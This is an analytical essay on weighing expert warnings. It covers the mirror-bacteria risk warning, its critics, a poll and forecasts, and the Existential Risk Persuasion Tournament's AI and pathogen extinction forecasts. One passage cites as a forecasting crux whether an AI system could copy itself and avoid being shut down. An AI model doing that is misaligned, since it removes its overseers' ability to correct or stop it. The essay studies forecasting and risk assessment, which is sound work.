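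Some of the scientists who now warn against mirror bacteria had wanted to build mirror cells. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass recall that they started work on a mirror cell around 2018 and looked forward to succeeding. Adamala told Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that her change of mind was "very gradual" and that nobody simply announced that the work would kill everyone. She and her colleagues then abandoned the project.

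Goldman advised novices to look at experts' interests, and here those interests favored rejecting the warning. Someone with a grant to work on mirror cells has a strong motive to find a flaw in the case against them. If even the scientists who hoped to build mirror cells couldn't find one, any flaw probably wasn't obvious.

The builders' change of mind is better evidence for some links in the argument than for others. Adamala is an expert on whether anyone could build a mirror cell, but she says other people's evidence convinced her about the health and ecological risks, so her signature adds little to theirs. On those risks, the judgment of the immunologists and ecologists matters most, and most of them had no mirror-cell project to give up. The builders' sacrifice was also limited, because the group wanted most research on synthetic cells and mirror-image molecules to continue.

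Their signatures were also good publicity. In Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, Relman explains that the group wanted the public to know that the scientists who had proposed mirror life were now calling for a ban. This was a sensible way to get a warning heard, but it gave the organisers a reason to seek out scientists who had changed their minds.

### The article and the technical report

The warning appeared on 12 December 2024. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) summarised the argument in Science, and a 299-page technical report set out the evidence. The article's 38 authors worked in nine countries and included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Their fields ranged from immunology and ecology to planetary science and policymaking (Stanford University, 2024). One of them, Jaspreet Pannu, wrote the article's first draft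 and revised it with five others, then all the authors could comment. Half of the 38 also helped write the technical report.

They concluded that mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences, and they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary.

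The argument is mostly qualitative. Adamala and colleagues called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and gave no probability of a catastrophe. McCarty and Moorhouse noticed that "may" and "possible" occur hundreds of times in the technical report. According to IFLScience, Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group who had once hoped to help create mirror life, said that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate" of the risk.

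This caution is reasonable, but members could have given rough probabilities with wide ranges, as the ice-sheet experts did. They could also have written down an estimate for each link before they saw the group's analysis. The article's only record of their initial views is the sentence "Most of us were initially skeptical". Suppose an immunologist's probability for the claim rose from 2% to 10% and an ecologist's from 40% to 80%. Both could honestly sign a statement that they had been sceptical and were now "deeply concerned", although the immunologist still thought the claim was probably false.

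The shared text also hides disagreements. Smith remembers the authors, including Nobel laureates, arguing over the wording in a single online document. They agreed to say that the ability to create mirror life was "likely at least a decade away". But Smith says that George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the 38 authors, thinks it might happen within a couple of years. If the authors differed as much about the danger, readers of the article could not tell.

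### What a failed refutation is worth

Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist in the group, told The New York Times that its members had all tried their hardest to "shoot it down" and had failed. How worrying this is depends on how often such a group would refute a false claim.

Smith's offhand estimate was that about one in 100 weird ideas like this one turns out to be a problem. At that rate, 100 alarming claims would include one true claim and 99 false alarms. If a panel catches 90% of the false alarms and never rejects a true claim, about ten false alarms and the one true claim will survive, so any particular survivor has about a 9% chance of being true.

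| Share of false alarms the panel catches | Chance that a surviving claim is true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |

Nobody knows which row describes this panel. Organisers could get some idea by giving a panel several threat analyses, including one in which they had planted a serious error. This would test a red team much as seed questions test individual experts.

Some errors would escape even an excellent panel of this kind. The group relied on published research, most of which scientists had done for other purposes, so a flaw that only a new experiment could reveal would have survived its review. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford who has followed the biosciences for about 35 years, says that in biology "it's almost always more complicated than we think it's going to be". He isn't convinced that mirror bacteria would end all life on Earth, though he thinks the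 risk is large enough to act on. (Complications could also make the danger worse than the group expects.)

The claim also became harder to refute. The experts' original task was to disprove that mirror cells would pose an existential threat. Relman later said that they had been "unable to disprove the possibility" of a threat to a great deal of life, and the article describes a scenario that its authors "cannot rule out". The first version could be refuted by showing that one link would probably fail, but refuting the last would require showing that some link must fail for every kind of mirror bacterium that anyone might make. Smith himself points out that it is very difficult to rule out the risk by experiment because mirror bacteria are a whole class of organisms. Almost no panel could refute a claim this cautious, so the experts' failure to do so is weaker evidence than Cooper's remark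 suggests.

### Who is missing from the list

People who found the argument unconvincing had no reason to sign the article, and it doesn't say how many declined. The 38 who signed could have been nearly all of 40 specialists approached, or half of 76. Bamber and colleagues, by contrast, reported how many experts turned down their ice-sheet workshops and why.

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, would have been a useful member of the group. He thinks mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and struggle to find food, and he told Zadeh that people who want a moratorium haven't dealt with this seriously enough. The group had considered food and reached the opposite conclusion, but a panel needs somebody who remains unconvinced, if only to make the others explain why they are so sure.

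Smith's best reply to the charge of selection bias is that everyone who had previously said they wanted to make mirror life has joined the discussion and now opposes making it. That would be much stronger evidence than 38 signatures, because the group is defined by what people wanted before they heard the argument. An outsider could check the claim by asking everyone who attended the 2019 workshop or shared the grant that followed. Ornes says only that "many" of the researchers involved in the workshop had reversed course by 2024.

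The secrecy before publication also limited criticism. Members mostly discussed the danger in small private meetings, and when Glass briefed a security committee of synthetic biologists in late 2024, its members had to keep quiet for a few more weeks. The group had good reason to be careful, since it was describing a possible weapon. It decided to publish because well-meaning researchers were otherwise likely to create mirror life eventually, and because an early warning would leave more time to decide what to do. The article invited experts to look for errors, and later workshops brought in more people, including the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which the group's fund requested.

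### The funder's prior concern

Open Philanthropy was looking for catastrophic risks, and anyone who looks for them will find more, real and imaginary, than someone who doesn't. It also stayed involved after asking the question. In their acknowledgements, Adamala and colleagues list its funding for work by Esvelt, Smith and two other authors, its past support for Relman on the same topic, and help from its staff. Three of the six people who drafted the article are among those five. Smith and another of the funded authors hold adjunct posts at the Venter Institute, though JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and its staff received no funding for the research. Wagstaff, who had helped to persuade Glass, is also the person named on the Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* grant for "scientist-led dialogues" about the threat.

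The acknowledgements mention no such support for the other 33 authors. Most of the underlying evidence came from scientists who weren't thinking about mirror life, so the funder could not have influenced their results. But the funder could have influenced which results the group looked for, how the group interpreted them, and which specialists heard about the problem first.

Critics also point to the funder's philosophy. Zadeh links Coefficient Giving to longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future and therefore takes even very unlikely threats to humanity seriously. Longtermism affects how small a risk is worth preventing, but not whether an immune system would detect a mirror bacterium. People can therefore accept or reject the group's biological claims whatever they think of longtermism.

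In response to this uncertainty, the group says that its recommendation doesn't require proof. Smith argues that scientists can pause work towards mirror life and resume it if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, but can't take back knowledge once it is public. Esvelt says that no fraction of the economy is worth risking humanity's entire future, and that nobody has seriously tried to refute the hypothesis.

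This is a good argument for caution even if the claim has only the 9% chance of being true from the middle row of the table. A 9% chance of a worldwide catastrophe, or even a 2% chance, is far too great a risk to take for bacteria whose main foreseeable benefit is making molecules that chemists can produce in other ways. The argument is weaker for restricting earlier research that has medical uses of its own, because a pause there could delay treatments. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes this objection and thinks mirror organisms are far beyond the reach of present-day science. The decision to restrict that research depends heavily on whether the probability is closer to 2% or 50%, and the panel's failure to refute the claim isn't enough to determine which.

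## How the mirror-bacteria warning was tested after publication

The scientists who published the warning in December 2024 invited others to look for errors in it. Over the next two years, outsiders examined it through a workshop, an ecological model, a live poll and a forecasting site. Only the workshop and the model dealt with the biology. The poll recorded the first impressions of a mixed audience, and the forecasters mostly predicted what governments would do.

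### The National Academies workshop

The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that James Smith directs, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop and helped pay for it. The workshop took place in Washington on 29 and 30 September 2025, with 26 presentations. Smith gave one, and Kevin Esvelt and Vaughn Cooper, who had also signed the warning, took part. But much of the first day was about the uses of mirror-image molecules, and the programme included Andrew Ellington, the synthetic biologist who remained unconvinced by the warning.

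The organisers asked, among other things, which methods of risk assessment would suit the subject. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, a former member of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, said that it was difficult, if not impossible, to quantify the risks and benefits of this research. Even for laboratory accidents with dangerous viruses, which have happened, estimates are very uncertain, partly because nobody knows whether laboratories reported them all. The National Academies' list of participants' main points includes no probabilities, not even wide ranges.

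The workshop did not seek a consensus, and its proceedings are easy to misquote. One speaker, Karl Thompson, made the point that "significant evidence to inform threat assessments is lacking". It sounds like a finding, but the National Academies neither endorsed nor verified it. Unlike the original article, whose authors share one text, the proceedings name the person who made each point.

### Ellington's objections

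Ellington argued that the danger depends mostly on two assumptions: that mirror bacteria would have few predators and that immune systems would not recognise them. He also doubted that the bacteria would grow well enough to compete.

Ellington's evidence on growth came from ordinary bacteria. An ordinary microbe given mirror-image food has much the same problem as a mirror microbe given ordinary food, so researchers can study the question without making a mirror microbe. Ellington showed a case in which bacteria grew very badly on mirror-image food. He called it extreme, but said that there generally seemed to be a "huge growth defect". He also acknowledged in his slides, which the National Academies published, that few studies have compared growth rates in this way.

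Ellington conceded part of the case on immunity. There is good evidence that mirror-image proteins provoke weaker immune responses than ordinary ones, and he thought it reasonable to suspect that the body's first detectors would miss them. But the immune system has many other defences, some of which have little to do with handedness. Timothy Hand had raised and then abandoned a similar objection, though he was thinking of antibodies and Ellington listed more defences.

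The predators are mainly protists, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. The warning's technical report says that they might eat a significant number of mirror bacteria, but that nobody understands in detail how any protist recognises, swallows and kills its prey. Ellington thought that many protists eat almost anything. The National Academies quote him as saying that there was probably a protist somewhere that could "at least take a start at eating a mirror bacterium". To keep mirror bacteria in check, though, protists would have to finish eating them, and there would have to be enough protists wherever the bacteria spread.

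Ellington's slides conclude that the probability of a catastrophe is hard to evaluate on the available evidence but "likely much lower than has been argued". The article never gave a probability, so it is unclear how far the two sides disagree. Ellington may think the chance is 1% and suppose that the authors think it is 50%, but if most of them would have said 5%, the disagreement is much smaller than it sounds. The organisers could have found out how large it was by asking everyone for a probability.

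The proceedings list the questions that participants thought were still open, including whether mirror organisms would be vulnerable to natural predators. The rapporteurs credit that question to five people, including Ellington, the leading critic; Esvelt, who first developed the claim; and Cooper, one of its firmest defenders. All three therefore consider it unsettled. James Wagstaff, who had helped recruit the original group, asked for a research agenda that would narrow the gap between the experts' assessments.

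Ellington and the scientists who issued the warning still disagreed about what to do in the meantime. He wanted much more research before anyone considered a moratorium, while they wanted the restriction first. People can disagree about this even when they agree about the probability. The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo told the workshop that Americans tend to allow a technology until somebody justifies forbidding it, whereas Europeans prefer to assess all the risks first. She also warned that a moratorium with no stated conditions for ending it is a veiled prohibition. Smith asked for clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence.

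### The model and the missing predators

In May 2026 Pla-Mauri and colleagues concluded from ecological modelling that mirror bacteria were highly unlikely to establish themselves widely. David Relman, who had helped organise the original investigation, replied in published annotations that they had neglected the role of predation.

A population of microbes grows only if it multiplies faster than it dies. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a lake add 10% to their numbers every hour and lose 10%, with 6% eaten by predators and 4% dying from other causes. A newcomer that adds only 5% an hour will die out if predators eat it as readily as they eat the others. If predators ignore it, it loses only 4% an hour and spreads, even though it multiplies half as fast as the ordinary bacteria. A newcomer that adds only 3% an hour will die out either way.

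These invented numbers illustrate where the two sides disagree. Poor growth is reassuring by itself only if the bacteria would die out even without predators. Otherwise, whether they would persist depends on how much of the usual predation they would escape. A modeller can vary that figure and report where the conclusion changes, but finding its actual value requires studying real predators.

Biologists could study how far ordinary predators depend on handedness to detect, swallow and digest their food without making a mirror bacterium, by using existing microbes and the mirror-image molecules that chemists already make. Participants in the National Academies workshop suggested a similar approach to studying immunity, testing agreed mirror-image components in animals or lab-grown miniature organs. Some other gaps in knowledge would be dangerous to fill. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience,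 a British think tank, warns that indiscriminate research on mirror life could bring the threat closer, and has drawn up a framework for deciding which questions are safe to study.

If predators from many habitats ate regardless of handedness, Relman's objection would be much weaker. If most of them were deterred, the conclusion that mirror bacteria could not spread would depend on slow growth alone. Some results would be ambiguous, for example if predators swallowed the material but could not digest it. Nicholas Adams, one of the workshop's two chairs, noted that biologists mostly study organisms that have survived, while the fossil record is full of others that did not. Existing species may therefore give too favourable an idea of how a new one would fare.

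It would help if both sides said in advance which results would change their minds. At a meeting a few days after the workshop, somebody asked the sceptics what they would need to see before they supported stronger action. One wanted to know more about growth rates, predators and the immune system, but did not know where to draw the line. Another had already given a definite condition for going ahead, an effective way to control mirror life. The original article is also vague, since it requires "compelling evidence" of safety without defining it. Another participant wanted experts on both sides to publish what they were unsure of and what they thought needed debunking, which would be more helpful than another letter from people who all agreed.

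### A poll of people who had just arrived

Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, ran that meeting in Washington on 3 October 2025, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. More than 125 people took part, about two thirds of them online. They included life scientists, ethicists, policy analysts, congressional staff and many biosafety officers, who oversee laboratory safety.

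*A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* (2025), by the organisers Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, reports a live poll on how risky it would be to create mirror life. In the poll, 36% answered "don't know", 3% slightly risky, 27% moderately risky, 18% very risky and 16% extremely risky. Nobody said it was not risky at all.

According to the agenda, CSPO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Considerations for Mirror Life* (2025), the poll came before the first panel, so the audience had not yet heard any of the day's arguments. Most people who answered an opening question had spent ten hours or less reading about, discussing or researching mirror organisms. About 65 people had answered that question when the organisers prepared to move on. If the same number answered the question about risk, the 36% were about two dozen people.

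"Don't know" could also mean either that the respondent had not studied the subject or that nobody could know the answer yet. A biosafety officer who had never heard of mirror life and an immunologist who had concluded that the evidence was insufficient might both have chosen it. One participant noticed this ambiguity and suggested adding an "unknown" option, because the subject was largely theoretical. The transcript published by Gillum and colleagues shows that the organisers had deliberately left out such an option to make people commit themselves.

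Of all respondents, 34% called the project very or extremely risky, but the share rises to 53% when those who gave no rating are excluded. The word "risky" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to either the likelihood or the size of the harm. The Royal Society left out its experts' risk scores because of the same ambiguity.

Gillum and colleagues say the audience's views matter because these are the people who would carry out and regulate the research. That is a good reason to hold the poll, and the many "don't knows" suggest that biosafety officers would need help if they received a proposal in this field. But the organisers go too far when they see "deep uncertainty even among experts" in the results. Most of the respondents were experts in something else, and the published figures do not separate the professions, so the poll can't show whether immunologists are uncertain about immunity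 or ecologists about predators.

On another question, about 80% said yes when asked whether rules for research on mirror-life *components* "should be contemplated at this stage". This was the day's broadest agreement, and the wording helped to produce it, since agreeing to contemplate rules commits people to little. When the organisers asked whether research with the goal of creating mirror life should be prohibited, 42% were unsure, 31% said no and 27% said yes.

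Before lunch the organisers asked whether the morning's discussion had changed people's views on efforts to create mirror life. About 60% said somewhat, and about a third said no. The organisers did not ask which way people had moved or repeat the original question, so we can't tell whether the audience had become more or less worried. At the end of the day, two biosafety professionals said they felt better, mainly about mirror-image molecules. A third biosafety professional had moved to the middle since an earlier meeting in Paris, because there were not enough data. Repeating the original question and reporting the answers by profession would have taken a few more minutes and made the poll something like a two-round Delphi study.

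### Forecasts that nobody scored

In June 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site, began asking its users about mirror life to support a RAND project on scientific milestones, possible regulations and ways to monitor the research. The table shows the users' forecasts from around December 2025, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

| Event | Deadline | Crowd's probability |
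|---|---|---|
| An international forum such as the World Health Organization formally addresses mirror organisms as a biosecurity concern | End of 2030 | 63% |
| A major non-governmental funder restricts research on mirror biology or requires oversight of it | End of 2030 | 46% |
| A US, EU or UK agency places the research under rules for work that could be misused | End of 2030 | 45% |
| Mirror-image materials or products appear on certain national or international control lists | End of 2032 | 28% |
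| Scientists build a synthetic cell from chemically made components | Start of 2035 | 10% |

A sixth question was about another laboratory milestone, and none of the six was about whether mirror bacteria would evade immune systems or escape their predators. The RAND Forecasting Initiative instead presented the danger as background, telling forecasters that scientific consensus was "shifting toward the view" that the risks of creating mirror life outweighed the benefits. Its reading list included the technical report, the original article and the fund's website, but nothing by Ellington.

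The policy questions are reasonable for somebody planning regulations, but they provide little evidence about the biology, because governments would be reacting to the same warning whether it was right or wrong. Suppose governments had a 60% chance of regulating the research if the danger were real and a 50% chance if it were not. Somebody who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should then raise that to only about 12% after learning that governments had regulated the research.

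The pages for four of the five questions in the table describe them as unscored, including the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will government agencies in the U.S., EU, or UK classify mirror biology* (2025) and *Will mirror reagents or products be added to the Australia Group* (2025). Their criteria for deciding the outcome were only "theoretical", and forecasting on them closed on 1 July 2026, years before the deadlines. The question about funders closed on the same day and probably has no score either. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that forecasters received accuracy scores only after an administrator had resolved a question.

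The site has since shut down. According to its archive, it published 409 questions and scored 298. The archive preserves only the scored questions, with their outcomes and the changes in the crowd's forecast. The mirror-life forecasts are therefore missing from the record of the crowd's accuracy.

One of the questions may already have an answer, although nobody is left on the site to rule on it. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror organisms be formally addressed as a biosecurity concern* (2025), a guidance document from the World Health Organization would have counted as a "yes". The organisation published questions and answers on mirror life in 2026, which might qualify. If they do, the crowd's 63% forecast would earn a Brier score of about 0.14, better than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

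The programme had once tried a way to score forecasts on a question that might never be settled. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the consensus crowd forecast on October 1, 2021* (2021) asked 99 forecasters to predict what the crowd would believe on that date about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. The organisers could score these predictions within months, but the method rewards forecasters for predicting the crowd's opinion even when they know it is wrong.

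Questions about forthcoming experiments would avoid this problem. For example, before a laboratory tested a range of predators, Ellington, Relman and a group of generalist forecasters could each estimate how many of them would eat bacteria regardless of handedness. The answer would arrive in months or a few years. It would show who best understood a link that both sides consider important, though it would not give the probability of a catastrophe.

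### How institutions used the warning

Institutions began to repeat the warning long before anyone had tested it. In January 2025 the American Association of Immunologists told its members about the technical report in *AAI Members Among Those Calling for a Stop to Mirror Life Research* (2025) and noted that several of the report's authors belonged to the association. By Goldman's calculation, this notice adds almost nothing to the authors' own signatures unless other immunologists had checked the argument, though readers might take it as support from the profession that knows most about one of the links. The headline also broadened the warning from creating mirror bacteria to "mirror life research" in general.

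UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further. Charo told the National Academies workshop that, at least in a draft report, the committee was calling for an international precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, but that there was no mechanism to enforce one. A precautionary moratorium doesn't require showing that the danger is probable, and this one would forbid something nobody can yet do. The committee's call is therefore evidence that its members thought the possibility serious enough to act on, but not that they had settled the questions about predators and immunity.

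Charo also gave an example of official alarm that faded. In 2016 an American threat assessment listed gene editing among weapons of mass destruction, when security experts did not know how precise the new tools were. Later assessments described it as an emerging technology to watch, and eventually they stopped mentioning it. One participant at the Arizona State meeting said that parts of the biosecurity community were tired of preparing for novel dangers that never arrive. The gene-editing case is a reason not to treat a place on an official list as confirmation of a threat, though it doesn't show that mirror bacteria are harmless.

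In July 2026 RAND published advice on how governments should talk about the subject. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, found that few people outside specialist circles had heard of it, and that governments had neither set out policies nor worked out how to explain the risk. They recommended a communication strategy led by governments and based on five principles:

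- make the information accessible
- be transparent
- use analogies carefully
- tailor messages to each audience
- anticipate objections, misperceptions and inaccuracies

The need for the first four was clear at the Arizona State meeting, where speakers compared mirror life to genetic engineering in the 1970s, risky influenza experiments, nuclear physics and Frankenstein's monster. Participants also repeatedly had to explain that nobody was proposing to ban mirror-image molecules.

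The fifth principle needs more care because it lists objections alongside misperceptions. An official can correct someone who mistakenly thinks that mirror bacteria already exist. But the objection that protists might eat them raises a question that Esvelt and Cooper also consider open, and an honest official would have to say so.

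## The existential-risk tournament: can forecasting settle a remote claim?

The forecasting site that asked about mirror life closed before anyone could score the answers. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament knew from the start that their main questions would stay open until 2100. From June to October 2022, they asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts how likely AI, pathogens, nuclear war and other dangers were to devastate humanity. They wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who forecast well over a few years agree about the rest of the century.

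### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then mixed the two groups, and finally showed each team another team's arguments. Each team wrote up the best case for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower figures, and any remaining disagreements. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

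The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said that teams would try to change other people's minds in the right direction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed measuring this by how much an explanation improves its readers' Brier scores. If a reader moves from 30% to 60% and the event happens, the reader's score improves from 0.49 to 0.16, so the explanation scores +0.33. If the event doesn't happen, the explanation scores −0.27. For questions that would not resolve for decades, the organisers instead rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

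### The gap between the groups

The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows cover all causes and all experts, while each of the others covers one cause and, among the experts, includes only those in that field. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
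|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% |

The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and more than 80 times for pathogens, although the gap in percentage points was largest for AI.

The expert estimate for pathogens comes from seven people. Williams, who wrote up the biological forecasts, reports that 14 biorisk experts started the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and that half had dropped out by the final survey. The organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than others in their field. They also kept the questions about pathogen extinction out of the team discussions, because written arguments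 might have given somebody dangerous ideas. The two groups therefore never debated the forecast on which their estimates differed by the largest factor.

The two groups did debate some of the ways such a disaster might begin, and they mostly agreed, with fairly similar forecasts for laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimate to its parts, or that the experts had other routes in mind. An analyst who had seen only the totals would have looked for a disagreement about weapons or laboratories, where the groups hardly differed.

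Teams forecasting natural epidemics usually started from history. Many estimated a 0.3 to 0.35% chance each year of an epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, or 21 to 24% over the 78 years to 2100. Most forecasters then lowered their estimates because vaccines, antibiotics and surveillance have improved. Human extinction has never happened, so forecasters have no historical rate to start from.

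Forecasts this small also depend on how the question is asked. In a companion survey, members of the public gave a median of 5% for extinction when they answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. Readers raised this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which published the tournament's results, and a staff member replied that the effect was probably weaker for people who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That seems right, but even an effect a thousandth as large would change an answer several hundredfold.

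### Four months without much movement

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing clues about the future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views and feel freer to do so when they can't be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

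The tournament's format may be partly to blame. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. Another wanted to discuss the assumptions in depth on calls, but had only comment threads.

The organisers tried again with fewer people, one subject and more contact between participants. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried group were specialists recommended by the funder's staff and people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups had eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median member of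 the worried group.

The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the arguments they heard were not why they changed their forecasts. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes should narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by about 1 point.

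A made-up example shows why a crux does so little to settle the disagreement. A worried forecaster who puts the risk at 20% gives the crux event a 40% chance, and would go to 35% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% gives the event a 2% chance, and would go to 2.5% if it happened and about 0.05% if it didn't. An event such as a frightening demonstration could therefore make both more worried and still widen the gap between them, from about 20 points to more than 30. The gap shrinks, to about 10 points, only if the event doesn't happen.

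When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider range of terrible outcomes, the groups' medians were 40% and 30%. The groups disagreed mostly about speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. They also distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the worried group was readier to accept. Every cross-disciplinary threat claim is an argument with several steps, so a panel of superforecasters may discount it before examining the steps.

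One reader wrote that if an argument doesn't persuade people chosen for their record of good predictions, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough. This depends on whether their record covers the right kind of question.

### Who was right by 2025

The organisers now counted 172 questions, apparently because they treated each part of a question separately, and by the middle of 2025 they knew the answers to 38. They published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three tests of language models (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

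| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| The score it reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| The score it reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four tests are closer to a single test than to four independent ones, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was going to be wrong about all four. Multiplying the ratios as if the tests were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the fair figure may be nearer 3 to 1.

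The superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would progress, but that does not show that the experts were right about extinction either. Fast progress is one step in the experts' argument. A mathematics score does not test the later steps, such as whether a powerful system would turn against people and whether it could kill all of them.

In other fields the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

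Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they didn't beat two simple rules, that nothing will change and that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The no-change rule has also been right about human extinction every year so far, and would stay right until the year extinction happened.

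The organisers had hoped that the most accurate forecasters would agree about the long run, but they didn't. Short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with forecasts of each long-run risk, so nobody can use the accuracy scores to choose between 0.38% and 3%. Short-run skill may still be relevant, because 38 questions are a small sample and several of them measured the same thing. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treated the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes, while warning that they might be wrong. Those forecasts may be the best available, but the scores can't be used to choose between two medians that differ by a factor of 80.

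More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Why a rare event can't settle the argument

Suppose one forecaster gives every event on a list a 1% chance, another gives each event 5%, and the first is right. If we start with no idea which of them to believe, how many outcomes would it take to show that the first is right?

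Each time an event fails to happen, the odds in favour of the first forecaster rise by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Each time one does happen, they fall by a factor of five. Since 99% of the events don't happen, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.99 ln(0.99/0.95) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.05) ≈ 0.0247

per question. To reach odds of 20 to 1 it has to rise by ln 20, which is about 3.0. Dividing one by the other gives about 120 questions. With luck 73 would be enough, if none of the events happened, but a single event cancels about 39 quiet results.

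The 120 questions have to be independent, and a hundred questions about AI in the same decade are not. The tournament's own disagreement is even harder to settle. If the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is correct, it would take about 160 separate histories of the twenty-first century to favour it over 3% by 20 to 1, and we have only one. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if AI caused human extinction. If humanity gets through the century without that happening, someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts should end up 50.7% confident in the lower one.

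Organisers could collect 120 unlikely events of other kinds, such as coups and severe earthquakes, and check whose 1% forecasts come true about 1% of the time. These would be seed questions, but skill at judging coups may not carry over to AI.

A different scoring rule helps a little. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. If a disaster occurs, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.01% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2, and anyone who called it impossible gets minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. This gives forecasters a good reason to think hard about whether a probability is small or tiny, but their scores still won't differ much unless the disaster happens.

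### Asking about something nearer

A conditional tree replaces one remote question with a series of nearer ones. Forecasters might first estimate how likely AI is to become very good at writing software by 2030, then forecast economic growth in each case, and finally estimate the probability of a catastrophe at the end of each path. The overall forecast is the sum of these catastrophe probabilities, each weighted by the probability of its path. This method multiplies conditional probabilities along a chain and adds branches for the cases where a link fails.

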